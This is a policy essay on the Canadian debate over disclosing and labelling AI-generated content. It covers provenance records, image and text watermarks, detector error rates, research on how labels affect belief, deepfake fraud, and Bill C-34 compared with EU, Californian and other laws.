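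The CBA's main concern, in a submission written by its privacy and intellectual property law sections, is that too much disclosure could be almost as unhelpful as too little. According to CBA National's summary, disclosure should depend on whether AI "materially affects people's ability to trust what they see", not merely on whether AI was used.

Much ordinary editing now uses AI. A radio producer might use it to remove traffic noise from an interview, or to make a politician appear to say something she never said. If every use of AI required a label, both recordings would carry the same one, and listeners would soon learn to ignore it, even on the fake. The CBA would require disclosure only for the fake, because removing the noise does not change what the recording represents.

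According to CBA National, people need to know when they are dealing with AI, particularly where it could affect their rights, as in medicine, finance, employment, legal matters and public services. The Canadian Bar Association also warns that too many overlapping or trivial incident reports could hide the few that need attention.

The CBA objects to duties that apply regardless of risk, but the proportionate rules it favours can still be strict. It also wants clearer rules on liability, record-keeping and data protection, extra protection for children and vulnerable users, and duties on businesses that use AI agents.

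The drawback of a risk-based rule is that someone has to judge the risk, and whoever judges it first often has a financial interest in deciding that no label is necessary. A car dealer who uses AI to brighten a photograph and remove a scratch might call both edits retouching, though only the second would give the buyer a false idea of the car. A universal rule would be easier to enforce but would produce many labels with no useful information. Official examples of material changes could settle many ordinary cases.

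OpenMedia partly agrees with this, although it calls for stronger regulation. To avoid "disclosure fatigue", it would limit consumer notices to consequential decisions, uses of consumers' data, and points where they can appeal or choose a human. The two organisations would probably agree in many cases on when a notice is needed, but OpenMedia puts more weight on what people can do after reading it.

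### Cost, trade secrets and small firms

Business groups also favour proportionate rules, but they put more emphasis on the cost of compliance. Much of their published argument dates from the debates over Bill C-27 and copyright. In its *Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED)* on the planned code for generative AI, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce accepted the need for rules but asked that the code stay voluntary until AIDA became law. AIDA never became law, so the voluntary code that the Chamber supported as a temporary measure is still in place.

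The Chamber also wanted clearer definitions in C-27. Its representative told a parliamentary committee that the bill should be consistent with existing provincial and international norms and standards, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. This argument concerns how to write a transparency law and is compatible with having one.

Other objections are about feasibility. A submission published in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that a large model's training material may contain millions or even billions of entries. It argued that any record-keeping duty should be narrowly tailored to its purpose. If the purpose is to help copyright owners enforce their rights, there is little reason to apply the duty to a company that trains a private system on its own documents.

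Trade secrets are a further concern, particularly for developers. A detailed account of training data could show competitors where a company found its data and how it selected them. AIDA's exception for confidential business information reflected the same concern. This concern applies mainly to the second part of Geist's Act, because a company can publish its policy on calling the police, or the number of demands it received, without revealing how it built its model.

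Much of the cost of understanding a new law is the same whatever the size of the company, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A bakery with a ready-made chatbot on its website could easily tell customers they are talking to AI, but it could not describe the chatbot's training data. This is a good reason to limit what small deployers must do, but not to exempt the large developers that supply them.

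Some AI companies would rely more on voluntary measures. A month before the Canadian consultation opened, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, outlined a policy for the United States in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). He proposed adapting existing laws to cover widely used AI applications. For the most advanced models, an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight would set safety standards and verify voluntary independent audits. Walker and the CBA both prefer to match rules to risks, but the CBA would make some disclosures compulsory. Under Walker's proposal, the companies with the most to hide could decline an audit, and the public might then learn less about them than about other companies.

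### Creators, AI safety groups and First Nations

Music creators support the second part of Geist's Act but want it for a different purpose. SOCAN, which represents more than 200,000 songwriters, composers and music publishers, wants laws requiring AI companies to track and disclose the songs they train on. It says that without this information, creators don't know how or when AI companies use their music and struggle to get fair compensation. The Songwriters Association of Canada's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of Music Creators* (2025) also treats disclosure as a means to licensing, enforcement and payment.

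Geist wants creators to be able to opt out, but he opposes new licensing requirements. He fears that if Canadian works became more expensive or harder to use, developers would leave them out, and AI systems would reflect less of Canadian culture. He also favours an exception in copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The Songwriters Association of Canada says that a commercial exception of this kind would severely undermine creators' rights. Both sides could therefore support the same disclosure duty but disagree about whether a songwriter whose work is on the list should be paid.

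Groups that worry about much more powerful AI do not fit any of the three positions well. AIGS Canada (2025), an AI safety and governance organisation, urged the government to prepare for smarter-than-human AI and to lead an international response. It warned that governments might have less than 18 months before leading companies developed such systems. In a parliamentary committee transcript published by the Government of Canada, a witness wanted the government to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat that could cause human extinction.

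Reports from developers could help governments notice that such a system was close, but they would not stop a company from building it. On this view, the dispute about which videos need labels is minor, and the most useful disclosures would be about the abilities of unreleased models.

The Assembly of First Nations raised a more basic question about who has the authority to decide. In an objection to Bill C-27 that OpenMedia quoted in the joint statement on AIDA, the Assembly said "there was no Nation-to-Nation consultation between Canada and First Nations". It also described First Nations' right to data sovereignty, or authority over data about their own people and communities, as essential to other rights. A company that published a full list of its training data could still have collected some of it without a First Nation's permission. Disclosure would reveal this afterward, whereas data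 sovereignty would let the First Nation refuse beforehand. This resembles OpenMedia's argument for consent, except that the right belongs to a nation as well as to individuals. Inviting First Nations to answer a public survey also differs from the Nation-to-Nation consultation the Assembly asked for.

### Where the three views agree and part

Geist, OpenMedia and the CBA all want the law to require some disclosure, alongside other legal protections. They differ most on how much Parliament should do at once.

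| Question | Shared by all three | Disclosure as the foundation | Disclosure with power to act | Disclosure in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What should companies disclose? | Some information, by law | Safety policies, training works and government demands first | Enough for people to refuse or contest AI use | Uses of AI that affect trust or rights |
| What else is necessary? | Better protection of personal data | Privacy reform now, other rules if needed | Consent, human appeal, risk tiers and bans | Clearer rules on liability and record-keeping |
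| What is the main danger? | Rules that do not help people | Hasty rules that weaken privacy or soon go out of date | Notices about AI that people cannot avoid | So many notices that people ignore them |

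## Whether labels and hidden marks can identify AI-generated content

Geist, OpenMedia and the CBA disagree about when people should see a label. But labelling a picture as AI-generated requires knowing that AI made it. If the creator doesn't say so, a social media platform or a viewer has to rely on a signed record in the file, a hidden watermark, or software that guesses from the content alone. ISED asked which methods would help Canadians most. None of these methods is reliable by itself, and they fail for different reasons.

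### A signed record in the file

The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Meta and OpenAI. When ChatGPT generates a picture, OpenAI's software writes a record of the tool that made it. It then uses the image data to calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The software stores the hash in the record and adds a digital signature that only OpenAI can produce. To check the picture, a platform recalculates the hash from the file it received, compares it with the stored one, and verifies the signature.

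This makes it very hard to forge a record or attach it to another picture. But the check also fails after harmless changes, such as saving the picture at a smaller size, and many programs discard the record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, changes of file format and screenshots among the ways the information gets lost.

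Viewers cannot tell from an intact record alone whether to believe a picture. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events. A genuine photograph of a riot can have an intact record and still mislead people if someone posts it as a riot in a different city.

C2PA can also show that a photograph came from a camera. Some camera manufacturers and news organisations are adopting it for this purpose, and OpenMedia wants the government to promote it for content made without AI. That would help a newspaper whose readers doubted a real photograph, but it would do little for the many genuine pictures that have no C2PA record.

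### A hidden watermark in the image

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive even if the record is lost. Many current systems use two neural networks. An encoder hides a message, written as a string of ones and zeros, by slightly changing many of the picture's pixels. A decoder then tries to read the message. Developers train the two together and damage the pictures before they reach the decoder, for instance by compressing them, so that the decoder learns to read imperfect copies.

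The decoder produces a string of ones and zeros for any picture, even one with no watermark, so the software needs a statistical test. Suppose the watermark's message is 100 digits long. On an unmarked picture, each digit has an even chance of being right, so about 50 will match. The chance of 75 or more matching is about 3 in 10 million. If 90 match, the picture almost certainly contains the watermark, even though compression has changed ten digits.

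In practice, false alarms can be far more common. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) compared openly available watermarks for images, sound and video. The built-in detector for TrustMark, one of the image watermarks, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked pictures, depending on the version. The detector corrects errors in whatever it reads without knowing which message to expect, so it can turn meaningless digits into a valid message.

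They recommend checking for one expected message instead. That is easy for a company looking for its own mark. A platform that receives pictures from dozens of AI companies would need to know all their messages, or the companies would have to agree on a common one.

The benchmark also covered fingerprints, which don't require changing the picture. The software calculates a compact description of each picture and searches a register for a match. A fingerprint can reconnect a copy with its lost record, but only if someone registered the original. The risk of a wrong match grows as the register gets larger. At a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million per comparison, a search of 10 million pictures would produce one wrong match on average.

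Kazempourradi and colleagues found that a watermark, a fingerprint or both identified 69% of altered image copies. Their benchmark did not cover closed commercial systems, so this figure may not apply to SynthID, the Google watermark that OpenAI now also adds to its images. The researchers also review other work showing that a determined person can remove invisible watermarks of this general kind.

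### A hidden pattern in the words

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because plain text has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and often has several good options for the next one. The Free Press Journal explained that a secret key influences which of the equally natural options Anthropic's model Claude picks.

InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) describes the usual method of watermarking text. For each word, the software uses a key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the green words slightly more likely. The lists keep changing, so readers don't notice the watermark. Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count how many words are green.

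If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a person who has never seen the lists will use about 100 green words in a 200-word passage. If the watermark raises the share to 65%, the passage will contain about 130. Fewer than one in 50,000 human-written passages of that length would contain at least that many by chance. In a 20-word passage, 65% is 13 green words, and about 13% of human-written passages that short would have at least that many.

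Editing has a similar effect. If someone replaces half of the 200 words, the expected count falls to about 115, and roughly 2% of human-written passages would score that high. In practice the count falls further, because each new word also changes the list for the words that follow it.

InfoQ reports that watermark detection becomes much weaker in passages shorter than about 60 tokens. Repetitive code is also hard to check, because there is often only one sensible way to continue it and ordinary code can match the green list by chance.

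In July, ISED noted that many experts considered text watermarks too immature for reliable use. Companies have since introduced them, largely because of European law. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models released in the European Union (EU) on or after August 2, 2026 support marking at launch. OpenAI extended its marking work to text in the EU in October.

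The companies' adoption of the technique does not make it more accurate. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reported that Anthropic does not offer its watermark as definitive proof. If a journalist quotes a long answer from Claude, her own article could contain the watermark. A text with no detectable watermark may still be AI-generated. It would be unfair to fail a student or reject a manuscript on this evidence alone.

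### Software that guesses

Developers train a classifier on large numbers of real and generated pictures to recognise faint traces that image generators leave behind. Because it doesn't need a deliberate mark, it can examine content from companies that refuse to add one. But according to Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, classifiers still perform poorly on altered pictures and on pictures from generators they were not trained on.

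Pinterest uses classifiers alongside metadata to identify AI-generated content, and YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026. Creators can remove a label this system applied, but not one based on a more reliable signal. In August, the online publication Indicator found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of them.

A detector with a low error rate can still wrongly flag many pictures if most of them are real. In an illustrative batch of 10,000 pictures, 200 are synthetic. A detector that catches 95% of the synthetic pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones would make 190 correct flags and 98 false ones, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

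If the false-alarm rate were 5.9%, the lowest of the TrustMark results, the detector would wrongly flag about 578 real pictures, and three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. If half the pictures were synthetic, the original detector would make 4,750 correct flags and only 50 false ones. An advertised "95% accuracy" is therefore very little help in deciding whether to trust a particular flag.

Photographers can lose credibility or work if their photos are wrongly labelled as AI-generated. Yet *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal an AI label on human-made content.

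### One image from ChatGPT to a screenshot

Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to make a fake photograph of a wildfire outside a Canadian town. He crops it in an editing program and posts it on a social network, where another user takes a screenshot and shares it. The table shows what would probably happen to each signal.

| Step | Signed C2PA record | Hidden watermark | Platform label |
|---|---|---|---|
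| ChatGPT generates the image | Present and valid | Present | None yet |
| An editor that supports C2PA crops it | The editor adds the change and signs a new record | Likely to survive | None yet |
| An editor without C2PA support crops it | Missing, or fails the hash check | Likely to survive | None yet |
| The platform processes the upload | Usually lost | Often survives | Appears if the platform reads a signal and acts on it |
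| Another user takes a screenshot | Lost | May survive | Lost, unless it was visible on the screen |

The platform has only a short time to read the record before its own software discards it, and not all platforms do. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded an OpenAI image in September. Instagram and X labelled it, but TikTok did not. When they downloaded their test files, they found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals, but not those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could detect.

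By the time the screenshot circulates, the watermark may be the only remaining signal, and finding it would require a suitable detector. OpenAI offers a public detector for its own images. If the detector finds no signal, the result is inconclusive, because the picture may have lost its marks or come from a different company. That result would not help a town resident tell during an evacuation whether the picture was AI-generated.

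People can see a visible mark in an image without using a detector. Snapchat, for example, overlays a small ghost icon on its AI images, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). But people can miss such marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues found visible signs of AI in 31 of 141 posts with AI-generated or computer-rendered content, and in 14 of those 31, the only sign was a small Gemini symbol in the corner.

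### How often platforms show a label

In October 2025, Indicator tested whether platforms label AI content by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

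Some of these failures had little to do with the limits of the technology. The IPTC, a standards body for the news media, reported that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta had marked the images with a metadata field defined by the IPTC, and Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA records. The platforms could have solved much of this problem by reading each other's signals.

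The results had improved by September, when Rijsbosch and colleagues tested files from ten AI tools. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17. Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% suggests that a platform can improve quickly, but it is not a precise measure of progress because the tests used different tools and only a few files.

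Those uploads were an easy test, because 15 of the 17 files still had machine-readable signals. To see what happens to content from ordinary users, the researchers also collected 10,722 public posts, using search words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" along with some AI-related terms. They examined 500 by hand. Among the posts found by searching for risky subjects, they identified 43 deepfakes, 14 of which (33%) had a platform label.

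The true rate could be higher or lower because forty-three is a small number. The researchers also counted a post as synthetic only if they could see clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had not identified as synthetic had an AI label from the platform.

The label can also be hard to find. In the full collection, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible, and users had to open the post's description to see the rest. Viewers who scroll past in a few seconds probably won't open it.

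### What labels do to people's beliefs

Labels can make people more sceptical of fakes. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label. On average, labels reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, which are small effects.

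The effect of a label depended on its wording. In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. Labels that said only that AI had generated the image had little effect on whether people intended to share or like the post. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

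All the images in those experiments were misleading, so people who distrusted every image would have appeared to judge well. Höltervennhoff and colleagues avoided this problem by showing 1,354 people in the United States and the EU a mixture of true and false claims, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. Each person judged 24 posts. When a false claim had an AI image, a label raised the probability of a correct judgement from 82.1% to 84.9%.

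The labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled human-made images. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, although this difference only just reached statistical significance. They seem to have read "AI-Generated" as "false", and the absence of a label as a sign that the claim was true.

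In another group in the experiment, a third of the labels were wrong or missing. These participants recognised fewer of the false claims that came with AI images than the group with accurate labels did. The problem may be worse on real platforms, since Rijsbosch and colleagues found no label on two-thirds of the deepfakes about risky subjects. If people come to expect labels, a scammer whose video has none may benefit.

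Knowing that a video is fake does not always stop it from influencing people. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some were first explicitly warned that the video was fake. When asked about the person's guilt, most participants still relied on the video, even if they had believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out that the task explained some of this, since participants asked about a confession they had just watched may have assumed they were supposed to use it.

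Labels on text have mixed effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment with a representative sample of British adults, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had few broader effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Telling them that AI had written the message did not significantly change how much it persuaded them.

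That result is not necessarily a failure, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. It matters more for a government that hopes labels will reduce the influence of mass-produced political messages. The case for labels is generally stronger as a way to tell people how something was made than as a way to stop deception.

### How much AI makes something "AI-generated"

ISED acknowledged that people disagree about the threshold and gave several examples. A phone may process a photograph with AI before saving it. A journalist may use AI for a first draft and then rewrite most of it. A musician may sing her own vocals over a backing track made with AI. The department also asked whether the aim should be to tell people about any use of AI or only about content that misrepresents reality.

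Meta tried a broad definition, and its "Made with AI" label appeared on photographs that people had only retouched. After users complained, the company changed the wording to "AI Info", which is harder to dispute but less informative.

According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines do not count minor changes, such as cropping and colour adjustment, as manipulation. Changes to meaning or substance do count, including adding, removing or replacing an object. By this standard, using a phone to erase a person from the background of a picture is manipulation, but brightening the picture is not.

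The journalist's draft is a harder case, because a text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words and doesn't show who had the ideas. If she rewrites every sentence, she may erase the watermark but keep the AI's argument. If a colleague writes his own article and asks Claude only to tidy the grammar, the article could pick up a watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that this could happen to a press release drafted by a person. A reader who relied on the watermark to judge authorship could be wrong in both cases.

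The musician needs a label more detailed than yes or no. The label "AI-generated" would be unfair to her singing, and omitting a label would hide the origin of the accompaniment. "Vocals by the artist, backing track made with AI" would be accurate. OpenMedia's proposal for standard icons and categories could accommodate such a label if it had few enough categories for people to remember.

People applying the same detailed rules can still disagree. Rijsbosch and colleagues wrote a codebook based on the European guidelines and practised with it. When two of them then judged the same posts independently, their agreement on the main categories ranged from 79% to 98%. Platform moderators with less time would probably agree less often.

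The public may want a broader rule than many experts do. The 18 people in focus groups run by Höltervennhoff and colleagues tended to want labels on all AI images, though they were less certain about partly edited ones. The CBA would label far fewer images. Both aims could be met if files kept a detailed, machine-readable record of all AI use, but viewers saw a label only for changes that could mislead them. Photographers would then avoid labels for trivial edits, and investigators could still consult the record.

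### Whether provenance records expose authors

A detailed record creates a privacy risk. ISED noted the concern that systems for tracing content could identify the person who created or published it. Someone who makes a satirical video about a government, or edits footage of police violence, may have good reason to stay anonymous.

*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding user-identifying information in generated content so that investigators can trace misused content. This could help find a person who makes sexual deepfakes of a classmate, but a hostile government could use the same information to find a satirist.

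A mark can show that AI made something without showing who asked for it. InfoQ reports that Claude's text watermark does not encode the customer's identity, the prompt or details of the conversation. OpenAI says its public verification tool does not identify who created a file or why.

This is a good answer to the claim that labelling requires surveillance, but it depends on what companies choose to store. Some image watermarks can carry 256 bits. Just 32 bits allow more than four billion different numbers, enough to give each of an AI company's customers their own. Even a number that identified only the file could be traced to a person if the company logged who generated it. The police could then show the company a picture and ask which account it came from, much as they already ask who typed a particular prompt. C2PA records can also include the author's name.

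A government that wanted AI-generated content marked but not traced to a person could require the mark to identify only the tool or the company. It could also make authors' names optional and limit how long companies keep logs that link files to accounts. Investigators would lose some leads, but viewers would still learn that AI had made a picture.

### What would settle whether labels help

The experiments so far have been short and mostly conducted through online surveys. A better test would run for months on a real platform and show labels to some randomly chosen users but not to others. Researchers would then compare how well the two groups told true posts from false ones, including posts with genuine photographs and posts with unlabelled fakes. Labels would count as effective only if they made people better at this, and not just more suspicious.

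The audits used only AI-generated files, so they measured how many labels the platforms missed but not how many real photographs the platforms would have labelled by mistake. A fair audit would also include real photographs, some of them retouched, and report both error rates. The EU postponed its marking duty to December 2, 2026, for AI systems that were on the market before August 2. Repeating the 2026 tests after December 2 would help show whether the duty makes a difference.

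Outside researchers can't do all of this alone, because the platforms control what users see. Rijsbosch and colleagues also found that the data platforms offer researchers leave out AI labels. If a long trial showed that labels reduced belief in marked fakes but increased belief in unmarked ones, labels might help on a platform that marks nearly all deepfakes and do more harm than good on one that marks a third.

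## Who should have to label AI-generated content

In 2023, Doug and Victoria Lloyd, a retired couple in Ottawa, saw an online deepfake video of Elon Musk promoting a new investment. According to CTV News' *All our dreams are gone*, they followed a link, left their phone number on a website and were soon talking to a man who claimed to be a financial adviser. He spoke to them for hours a day over several months and got remote access to their laptop. By late November, their account appeared to hold about $500,000. When Doug Lloyd tried to withdraw money, the man became angry. The couple had lost $177,023 from a line of credit.

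The company behind the video software, the website that showed the video and the person who posted it could each have labelled the video as fake. Bill C-34 would require social media services to do the labelling. In its discussion paper, ISED mentions the Lloyds' case and asks whether developers, deployers or others should be responsible.

### What deepfake fraud costs Canadians

Canadians reported losing about $351 million to fraud in the first half of 2026, including $139.6 million to investment fraud, according to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Fraud Trends* (2026). The centre estimates that people report only 5% to 10% of fraud, so actual losses are probably much higher. Its *Fraud Prevention Month 2026* (2026) lists 3,867 victims of investment fraud in 2025, who also lost $351 million in total, or about $91,000 each.

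These totals include scams that involved no AI, and the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre does not give a separate figure for deepfakes. The centre warned about fake videos of politicians, celebrities and news anchors in *Fraud using Deepfakes* (2024), but the totals do not show that better video generators have increased investment fraud. Reported losses in the first half of 2026 were about 20% below the six-month average for 2025, although late reports could narrow the gap.

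An 86-year-old Ontario woman lost $900,000 after seeing a fake video of Prime Minister Mark Carney on Facebook, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Crypto Scam Defrauds Ontario Senior of $900,000* (2026). Another Ontario victim, Deborah Friesen, was watching craft videos when a fake Carney appeared in an advertisement, according to CP24's *‘I couldn’t stop crying’* (2026).

In The Dais' *Human or AI*, a survey of Canadian residents, 70% said they encountered deepfakes at least a few times a month. Residents over 60 were more likely to be unsure whether something was real. Actual exposure could be higher or lower, since people cannot report deepfakes they fail to recognise and may mistake genuine videos for fakes.

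ISED also cites KPMG's *AI fraud hits Canadian companies' bottom lines* (2026), which surveyed owners and executives at 251 companies in February 2026. Of these, 72% said AI-powered fraud had cost them between 1% and 5% of their profits over the previous 12 months. KPMG used a business research panel, left out companies with annual revenue below $50 million, and asked about fraud the companies had experienced, so the result doesn't apply to Canadian businesses in general. Respondents also had to judge whether an attack involved AI, which is hard to tell from a well-written phishing email. KPMG sells fraud-prevention services, so it has an interest in the subject.

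The most common attacks in the survey were AI-generated phishing emails and chats (60%), deepfake documents (39%) and phone calls with an executive's cloned voice (24%). Criminals can target a company directly with any of these, so labels on social media posts would make no difference.

### Bill C-34's labelling clause

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require the operator of a regulated social media service to "implement adequate measures to label" synthetic content, as far as is reasonable. Synthetic content means artificially made images, video or sound that people would probably mistake for a genuine recording.

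The definition depends on how realistic the result is, regardless of whether anyone meant to deceive or used AI. The fake Musk video would qualify, as would a convincing forgery made by hand in an editing program, but a cartoon of Musk would not. A realistic AI picture of an empty beach would also qualify, although the regulations could exempt it, because the duty would apply only to synthetic content that met their criteria.

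The regulations would also set the number of users above which a service had to comply. The government could add a smaller service if there was a significant risk that harmful content was accessible on it. But the bill's seven kinds of harmful content include hate and incitement to violence, not fraud. The law might therefore not cover a small site full of fake investment videos unless the site also carried one of the seven kinds.

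A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would decide whether a platform's measures were adequate. It would have to consider how well they caught synthetic content, how well they avoided labelling real content as synthetic, what was technically feasible, and the operator's size and resources. A platform would not automatically break the law by missing one video. It would have to describe its measures in a public safety plan, though it could leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information.

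The bill is less clear about how hard platforms would have to look for synthetic content. It does not require them to search proactively for harmful content, but synthetic content is a separate category, so that limit may not apply. Waiting for complaints would miss many fakes, while scanning every upload would catch more but also mislabel some genuine photographs.

The clause would impose no duty on developers of AI systems or on deployers that offer image or video generators to the public. It also excludes text and private messages, so a fabricated news article or a deepfake sent in a private chat would need no label.

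Geist objects that the clause does not fully solve the problem of identifying synthetic content that can mislead people. The exclusions and the difficulty of detection both support his objection. A platform can label only the fakes it recognises, and scammers have a strong incentive to remove the marks that would help it recognise them.

In its backgrounder, the Government of Canada (2026) makes a general argument for the bill based on how platforms work, citing serious risks "arising from the design and operation of their services". Voice Online's *New act will prevent children under the age of 16 from having* adds that there is currently little accountability or consistency in how platforms keep users safe.

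There is good reason to make platforms label AI-generated videos. Their software chooses which videos people see, they sell the advertisements shown between videos, and they are often the last companies able to warn viewers. But these reasons do not justify exempting developers, since the design of a video generator can also create risks.

The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* describes the duty in somewhat stronger terms than the bill itself, stating that services would need to label certain AI-generated content "to the best of their ability". That might well require more than the bill's standard of what is reasonable. MPs could settle the point when they consider amendments in the new year, but the main disputes have been about age limits and the definition of hate, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for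 amendments* (2026).

### How bans on deepfakes differ from labels

Canada already prohibits some deepfakes, whether or not they have a label. Bills C-16 and C-25 both became law on June 18, 2026.

The Government of Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (C-16, 2026) extended the offence of sharing intimate images without consent to AI-generated images of an identifiable person who appears nude, nearly nude or engaged in explicit sexual activity, if people are likely to mistake the image for a real recording. The maximum sentence is normally 10 years in prison. Threatening to share such an image is also an offence. Most of the act's reforms took effect on July 18, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026).

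Parliament kept the realism test, which limits the offence. In a commentary on the original bill, privacylawyer.ca (2026) explained that the offence would not cover a cartoonish or obviously poor imitation. According to Unpublished's *As feds look to criminalize deepfakes, advocates want a way to erase* (2026), the Canadian Bar Association warned that an unrealistic setting could also put a deepfake outside the law, such as one showing a sex act with an imaginary animal.

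Advocates had also asked Parliament to ban the creation of these images and to give victims a way to have them removed. The offence still covers only sharing the images and threatening to share them. C-34 would address removal by requiring regulated social media services to block such images, normally within 24 hours of a user's complaint.

C-25, the Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), makes it an offence to create or distribute, with intent to mislead, a realistic fake image or voice recording of certain people, including party leaders, candidates and election officials. The offence also applies outside Canada, and obvious parody or satire is exempt. In a backgrounder on the bill as introduced, the Government of Canada said the maximum administrative penalty under election law would rise from $1,500 to $25,000 for individuals and from $5,000 to $100,000 for organisations.

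This offence might cover some investment scams. Carney is on the list because he leads a registered party, but Musk is not. The section requires an intent to mislead but does not mention voters, so read literally, it would apply to a criminal who made a fake investment advertisement featuring Carney. However, the government described the aim as preventing people from misleading voters, so a court might interpret the section more narrowly.

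A ban depends on what a fake shows and, under C-25, on what its maker intended. C-34's duty to label would depend mainly on whether people could mistake the content for a real recording, so a filmmaker's realistic AI street scene might need a label even though it harmed nobody. A sexual deepfake harms the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake. A label can also warn people before they act, while a prosecution comes afterwards and only if the police can find the offender.

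Labels could also complicate prosecutions. Both offences require that people be likely to mistake the fake for the real thing, so a person who shared a sexual deepfake could argue that a prominent "AI-generated" label prevented any mistake. A court might reject that defence because the image itself was still realistic. Parliament could remove the doubt by stating that a label is not a defence.

### How other countries divide the duty

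ISED names the EU, California, South Korea and China among the places that now require AI companies to help people identify AI-generated content. FEDIL's *AI Act update* explains that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the duties between providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers. Providers must mark their systems' output so that software can detect it. Deployers must tell people when they publish a deepfake or AI-generated text on a matter of public interest.

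Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. A law amending the Act took effect six days earlier. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but changed much less about transparency, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Generative systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Companies do not have to mark content that was in circulation before August 2.

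The European Commission published guidelines on these duties in July, along with a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. According to ISED, the drafters removed or simplified some of the requirements in an early draft of the code because of concerns about the burden on companies.

The amending law also prohibited AI systems designed to generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with a grace period that ended on December 2, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. This ban therefore targets the supplier of the tool, whereas the offence in C-16 targets the person who shares the image.

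California's AI Transparency Act applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark in images, video and sound, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and added duties for large platforms from January 2027. Platforms will have to look for provenance data and show users what it contains, and they will not be allowed to remove it.

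China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require generators to add visible and hidden labels, platforms to check for them, and users to declare the AI-generated content they post. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to businesses that provide AI products, not to people who merely use them. The Korean government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

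| Law | Who has the duty | What needs a mark or label | Main exceptions | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Bill C-34 (proposed) | Operators of regulated social media services | Realistic synthetic images, video and sound that meet criteria in regulations | Text, private messages and smaller services | Administrative penalties, with a maximum based partly on global revenue |
| EU, Article 50 | Providers and deployers | Synthetic images, video, sound and text; deployers must disclose deepfakes and some public-interest text | Standard editing; text under human editorial responsibility; lighter disclosure for art and satire | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
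| California | Large generators; large platforms from 2027 | Images, video and sound | Text; services that offer only games, films or similar entertainment without user-generated content | $5,000 per violation, for each day |
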